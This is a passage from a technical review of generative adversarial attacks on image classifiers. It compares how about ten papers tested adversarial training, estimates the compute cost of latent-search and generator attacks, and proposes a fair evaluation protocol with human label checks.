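In the first few rounds, the fine-tuned generator learned to fool the classifier with more than 80% of its digits. After 30 rounds it could still do this, although the classifier had by then trained on about 2.4 million generated digits. Each time, 5,000 steps were enough for the generator to produce digits that the classifier misclassified.

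Dunn and colleagues also tried adversarial training against the latent search of Song, Shu and colleagues, but the search soon stopped finding images that fooled the classifier. Dunn and colleagues explain that when the generator is fixed, the classifier only has to become correct on the images it can produce, whereas fine-tuning the generator changes that set of images.

The two tests followed different procedures. Against latent search, the classifier trained for 300 steps on 64 newly found images each, or 19,200 images in total, without a pool or rounds. This is far less than a single round against the fine-tuned GAN, so extra training does not explain why the defence worked only against latent search. Still, a fairer test would use the same rounds for both attacks. The success against latent search may also be limited to simple images, since the latent-space training of Xiao, Yang and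 colleagues worked far better on MNIST than on CIFAR10.

The 80% fooling rate probably overstates the number of real adversarial examples. Nobody checked whether the digits in this experiment kept their intended labels, and Dunn and colleagues used the attack loss in 40% of the training steps instead of their usual 10%, which tends to make the digits less realistic. If about a fifth of the digits had lost their intended label, as in their test with human judges, about 64% would be real adversarial examples.

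Wrong labels would also affect the defence. If a fifth of the new digits had the wrong label, the classifier would learn from 16,000 wrongly labelled images per round. It could then misread more digits, and the generator would fool it more easily. Dunn and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy on real test digits after the rounds, which might have revealed such damage.

The experiment therefore shows that this form of adversarial training did not stop an attacker who could retrain the generator after each defence. Dunn and colleagues suppose that the classifier may still have learned to resist the kinds of attack from earlier rounds, but they did not test it against the earlier generators. The experiment also provides little evidence about attacks with a pixel limit, where the generator has far fewer images to choose from.

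### Keeping earlier attacks in training

The reset and the pool remove two possible causes of cycling from Dunn and colleagues' experiment. Because the generator starts each round from the same pretrained weights, it cannot lose attacks or realism over the 30 rounds. The pool keeps earlier attacks in the classifier's training data, whereas the classifier in Hamm and Mehra's experiment saw only the latest attack. The generator's continued success is therefore more likely to come from new kinds of adversarial digits than from a return to old ones, but this is an inference.

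To test this directly, a researcher could save the generator and the classifier after every round and try each saved generator on each later classifier, using newly generated digits. If the classifier from round 6 resisted the generator from round 5 but the classifier from round 20 did not, the classifier would have lost a defence. To test whether the generator also loses attacks, the researcher would have to train it continuously instead of resetting it. They could then save it at intervals and check whether its later versions still fool the classifiers that its earlier versions fooled.

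The pool is a form of replay that becomes less efficient over time, because by round 30 only one in thirty generated digits comes from the latest attack. The trainer could instead store the weights of earlier generators and use them to generate new digits. That would take less storage than millions of images, and the classifier could not succeed just by memorising a fixed set. The trainer could also choose how many digits come from the latest attack.

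Replay would work differently for the generator, because it trains on the classifier's responses. The trainer would have to save earlier classifiers and reward the generator for fooling both those and the current one. This might preserve old attacks, but the generator would spend part of its training on classifiers that are no longer in use.

Training several generators at once could produce varied attacks without waiting for a new round. In the two-dimensional example, one generator might move positive points down while another moved them up, and the classifier would have to reduce the coefficient of $x_2$ to resist both. However, generators trained against the same classifier may all learn the same attack. A reward for variety, like the one Jang and colleagues use within a single generator, might prevent this.

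Wang and Yu suggest training several generators and classifiers together, and adding ready-made adversarial examples to the training, but they tested neither idea. Hamm and Mehra describe a similar objective, in which the classifier minimises its loss against the strongest of several attack networks and gradient attacks. They left it for later work because it required too much computation.

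## Which attack papers tested adversarial training, and how

When a paper claims that an attack works against adversarial training, the claim may rest on any of three experiments:

- **Existing-defence test.** The researchers attack a classifier that was adversarially trained on some other attack, usually small pixel changes. The classifier has never seen images like theirs.
- **Retraining test.** They train the classifier on images from the new attack, then check whether more images from that attack still fool it.
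- **Attacker-retraining test.** They retrain the classifier, then let the attacker train again on the new classifier.

An attack that beats an existing defence might still fail once the classifier trains on the attack's images, and a classifier that resists the attack after this training might fail once the attacker adapts. Latent search has no weights to retrain, so the attacker can adapt by running a new search against the finished classifier, or could also fine-tune the generative model.

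The table compares ten attack papers. "Not reported" means the paper does not give the information, and a dash means the question does not apply or the answer is uncertain. Clean accuracy is for the defended or retrained classifier.

| Attack | Test | Attack new to the classifier | Clean accuracy | Labels checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Transformation Networks, Baluja and Fischer | None in the transfer tests | – | – | Informally, for chained attacks |
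| AdvGAN, Xiao and colleagues | Existing defence | Yes | – | Realism judged instead |
| AT-GAN, Wang and colleagues | Existing defence | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| AdvFoolGen, Ding and colleagues | Retraining | Only other versions of the same generator | Yes | No, called "not feasible" |
| Fine-tuned GAN, Dunn and colleagues | Existing defence and attacker retraining | Retrained versions of the same generator | Not reported after retraining | Yes, but not after retraining |
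| Latent search, Stutz and colleagues | Retraining, then a new search | Yes, PGD on pixels | Yes | Label taken from the decoder's class |
| MAELS, Li and colleagues | Existing defence or retraining (descriptions conflict) | – | Only undefended classifiers confirmed | Not reported |
| Tabular latent search, He and colleagues | None in the research questions | – | – | Outlier test instead |
| Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), Shaar and colleagues | Existing defence | Yes | Not reported | People asked only "original or modified?" |
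| Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), Khine and colleagues | Existing defence | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

Only Dunn and colleagues retrained both the classifier and an attack generator, and the generator continued to fool the classifier. Stutz and colleagues came closest to doing the same, but they did not retrain the generative model used in their attack.

Ding and colleagues say that a classifier retrained on AdvFoolGen's images from epoch 120 is fooled more often by images from epoch 360 than by those from epoch 180, but they do not give the fooling ratio for each epoch. The generator trained against the original classifier throughout, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the generator trained against the retrained classifier.

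### Attacking a defended classifier directly

Tests of existing defences also vary in how much the attacker knows. Besides the transfer tests described earlier, Wang and colleagues trained AT-GAN directly against defended classifiers, which is a much harder test of the defence.

The next table gives their success rates, in percent, on four MNIST classifiers adversarially trained with PGD-type examples. The classifiers' clean accuracy was between 98.5% and 99.1%. The PGD attack had 20 steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.3. The latent search was the one from Song, Shu and colleagues.

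| Classifier | PGD | Latent search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9 | 40.4 | 91.4 |
| B | 36.2 | 31.8 | 95.6 |
| C | 9.6 | 31.5 | 90.0 |
| D (fully connected) | 81.1 | 18.1 | 99.7 |

When AT-GAN was trained against classifier A, only 17.2% of its images fooled the defended classifier C. Training it directly against C raised this to 90.0%, so a transfer test alone would have made the defence look far stronger than it was.

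The comparison with PGD is less informative because AT-GAN has no fixed limit on pixel changes. Also, no one checked whether the digits it generated still matched their labels.

Label changes are an even bigger concern for the latent search in this table. Wang and colleagues list a weight of 0 for the term that normally uses a second classifier to preserve the label, so nothing in the objective stopped the search from changing a 3 into a real 8. In one version of their paper, 3.2% to 5.7% of the attack's MNIST images transfer to classifier C, while in another 20.1% to 23.8% do. The rates for AT-GAN and PGD are the same in both versions.

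### LGC against a robust transformer

Khine and colleagues tested LGC, their label-only attack, on an adversarially trained vision transformer (ViT) from RobustBench, a public collection of defended classifiers. LGC can keep enlarging its changes until the label flips, so the useful measure is the size of the change it needs. The table gives the median $L_2$ size of the change after 10,000 queries. HSJA and CGBA are the label-only pixel attacks described in the section on latent search.

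| Attack | Wrong label wanted | Ordinary ViT | Defended ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGC | any | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| CGBA | any | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| HSJA | any | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| LGC | one in particular | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| CGBA | one in particular | 8.3 | 20.5 |
| HSJA | one in particular | 9.4 | 36.1 |

Adversarial training made targeted attacks much harder. For untargeted attacks, LGC's median change was smaller on the defended classifier than on the ordinary one, although a defence should make larger changes necessary. The mean rose slightly, from 3.1 on the ordinary classifier to 3.3 on the defended one, so some photographs on the defended classifier needed much larger changes than most.

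One possible reason is that adversarially trained classifiers are often less confident on ordinary photographs. Many images may then lie close to the boundary with a similar class, such as another breed of dog, but still far from a particular unrelated class. The defended classifier's clean accuracy would help test this explanation, but Khine and colleagues do not report it. The two transformers may also differ in ways other than adversarial training.

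### The cost of searching during training

Adversarial training needs new attacks for every batch, so an attack that is affordable on 1,000 test images may be far too slow for training. LTA's 150 steps, each with four transformed copies, come to

$$150\times4=600\ \text{classifier passes per image}$$

LTA takes 600 passes, each of which runs the classifier forward and backpropagates a gradient. That is 60 times as many as the 10 passes in ten-step PGD. If training adds one pass to update the classifier, the totals are 601 and 11.

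This count leaves out the decoder, which LTA also runs forward and backward 150 times. LTA takes 38.14 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.53 for GI-FGSM, a pixel attack that Shaar and colleagues timed on the same V100 card. A V100 should need only a few seconds for 600 passes through ResNet-50, so Stable Diffusion's decoder probably accounts for most of LTA's time.

At that speed, one card would take about 565 days to attack each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs once, and training usually goes through the data many times. The estimate is somewhat high, because the timing test processed one photograph at a time and larger batches would use the card more efficiently.

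A trainer could also use a version of the search that needs less compute. LTA's random transformations mainly help transfer, so they may be unnecessary for a trainer who already has the weights of the classifier to be fooled. Removing them would reduce the classifier passes from 600 to 150. The search could also use fewer steps; Lin and colleagues used only five in their latent training. With ten steps and no transformations, the search would need no more classifier passes than PGD, and a smaller decoder would reduce most of the remaining computation. The trainer would then have to check that the finished classifier also resists the full search, since training against a weak search may leave errors that a longer one can find.

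LGC is even less suitable for adversarial training in its published form, because it uses up to 10,000 queries per image and each query runs both the decoder and the classifier. It also uses the classifier's labels to estimate a gradient that a trainer could compute directly. Khine and colleagues leave this use of LGC to future work.

### Keeping a generator up to date

A trained generator can produce adversarial examples without searching for each one. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues produced 1,000 adversarial digits in 0.2 seconds with AT-GAN, compared with 1.8 seconds with PGD and more than 15 minutes with latent search. These times exclude AT-GAN's training, part of which would need repeating as the classifier changes.

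Suppose the generator takes $U$ updates on batches of $B$ images, then produces $N$ images for the classifier to train on. If every update uses the classifier once per image, the cost is

$$\frac{UB}{N}\ \text{classifier passes per training image}$$

In each round of Dunn and colleagues' 30-round experiment, $U$ was about 2,000 and $N$ was 80,000, so each digit took about $B/40$ passes. With batches of 64, that would be 1.6 passes, well below PGD's ten, but this count excludes running the generator and discriminator.

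Training the generator takes little computation here because the classifier stays fixed for a whole round. If the generator has to adapt to every new batch, $N$ equals $B$ and training it takes $U$ classifier passes per batch. Five updates per batch would take half as many passes as ten-step PGD, while the 25 that Wang and Yu used on MNIST take two and a half times as many. Updating the generator less often saves computation, but the classifier may then train on attacks that no longer fool it.

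### What evaluation guidance asks for

Researchers who evaluate defences generally ask for adaptive attacks, which are attacks redesigned with full knowledge of the defence. AdvFoolGen's retraining test shows why. The retrained classifier has an eleventh class meant to catch the attack's images, and an image fools it only by avoiding that class. But the generator's loss favours the two least likely classes, and for an ordinary photograph the eleventh could easily be one of them. Retraining the generator without changing this loss might therefore push images into the eleventh class. An adaptive attacker would exclude that class from the possible targets and penalise any probability the classifier gives it.

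AutoAttack, the set of four attacks described in the previous section, is a standard minimum test for changes within a fixed pixel limit. It is useful for checking any classifier trained against a generator with the same limit, because it may find changes that the generator missed. But it does not search for changes such as removing a pullover's collar or reshaping a digit, so a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence that a classifier can handle unrestricted generated images.

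Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack against MobileNet-V2 on MNIST, where it succeeded 99.6% of the time, and then tried the resulting images on two other classifiers, where the rates were 8.8% and 32.8%. AutoAttack is designed to attack the classifier under test directly, so the lower rates do not show that it is weak. To evaluate the other two classifiers properly, they would have had to run it again on each one.

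RobustBench ranks defended classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack and makes many of them available for download, so researchers can test different attacks on the same classifiers. Its main rankings for adversarial attacks use fixed limits on pixel changes, so a high rank, like a good AutoAttack score, doesn't show whether a classifier resists attacks that exceed those limits.

The two 2026 attacks in the table appear to have been tested against older defences. The RobustBench classifier that Khine and colleagues attacked dates from 2022, judging by its name. For their adversarially trained targets, Shaar and colleagues cite ensemble adversarial training, a 2017 method that trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against several fixed classifiers. None of the ten papers tests a generative attack on a leading robust classifier from 2025 or 2026, so how well those classifiers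 would resist one remains an open question.

### A test that would fill the gap

Filling part of this gap would take little compute, because it requires no adversarial training. A researcher could download several of the strongest current classifiers from RobustBench and run latent search directly against each one. At LTA's speed, attacking 1,000 photographs would take about 10.6 hours per classifier on a single V100. Fine-tuning a pretrained generator against the same classifiers would show whether an attacker who can change the generator's weights does better.

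Finding out whether training on generated examples helps would take a larger experiment:

1. Train several copies of one classifier on the same data with ordinary training, PGD training, latent search, and a generator that keeps learning. Give every adversarial method the same total computing time, including the time to train or update its generative model.
2. Measure each finished classifier's accuracy on real images and on images that a decoder has reconstructed without an attack. The second figure shows how many errors come from poor reconstruction.
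3. Retrain the attack generator against each finished classifier, or start a new latent search. Give the attacker the same computing time for every classifier and several attempts from different starting points.
4. Repeat the attacks with generative models that played no part in the training, and run AutoAttack to measure robustness to small pixel changes.
5. Ask people what each successful attack image shows, and let them answer "unclear".

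Equal computing time matters because any benefit of the latent search might come only from the extra time it uses. In the time LTA's 600 passes take, a trainer could run many more PGD steps or train a larger classifier.

The held-out generative models should be of a different type from those used in training. For instance, if the classifier trained on outputs from a VAE-GAN, the test could use a diffusion model. Another saved version of the same VAE-GAN would be too similar, since there may be kinds of image that neither version can produce. Training the held-out model on a separate set of photographs would also reduce the overlap between the models.

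The people who label the images should not know the intended label or which classifier the image fooled. The measure to compare is then the share of all attempts that fool the classifier and keep their label:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde{x}_i)\ne y_i\big]\;\mathbf{1}\big[h(\tilde{x}_i)=y_i\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $f$ is the classifier, $h$ is the label that most people choose, and each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose 700 of 1,000 attacks fool one classifier and 420 of those images keep their label, so $S$ is 42%. Against another classifier, 500 of 1,000 attacks succeed and 450 of the images keep their label, so $S$ is 45%. The second classifier has a lower attack success rate by the usual measure, 50% instead of 70%, but it makes slightly more real errors.

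With 1,000 attempts per classifier, the sampling error in $S$ is at most about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference of around 5 points between two classifiers. Differences between training runs would add to this error, so each method would need several runs.

The most informative comparison would be between the PGD-trained and generator-trained classifiers when the held-out models attack them. If the generator-trained classifier had a lower $S$ only against its own generator, it would have learned little beyond resisting that generator. If it also had a lower $S$ against the held-out models, at similar clean accuracy, that would be good evidence that training on generated examples protects more broadly than PGD training for the same computing time.
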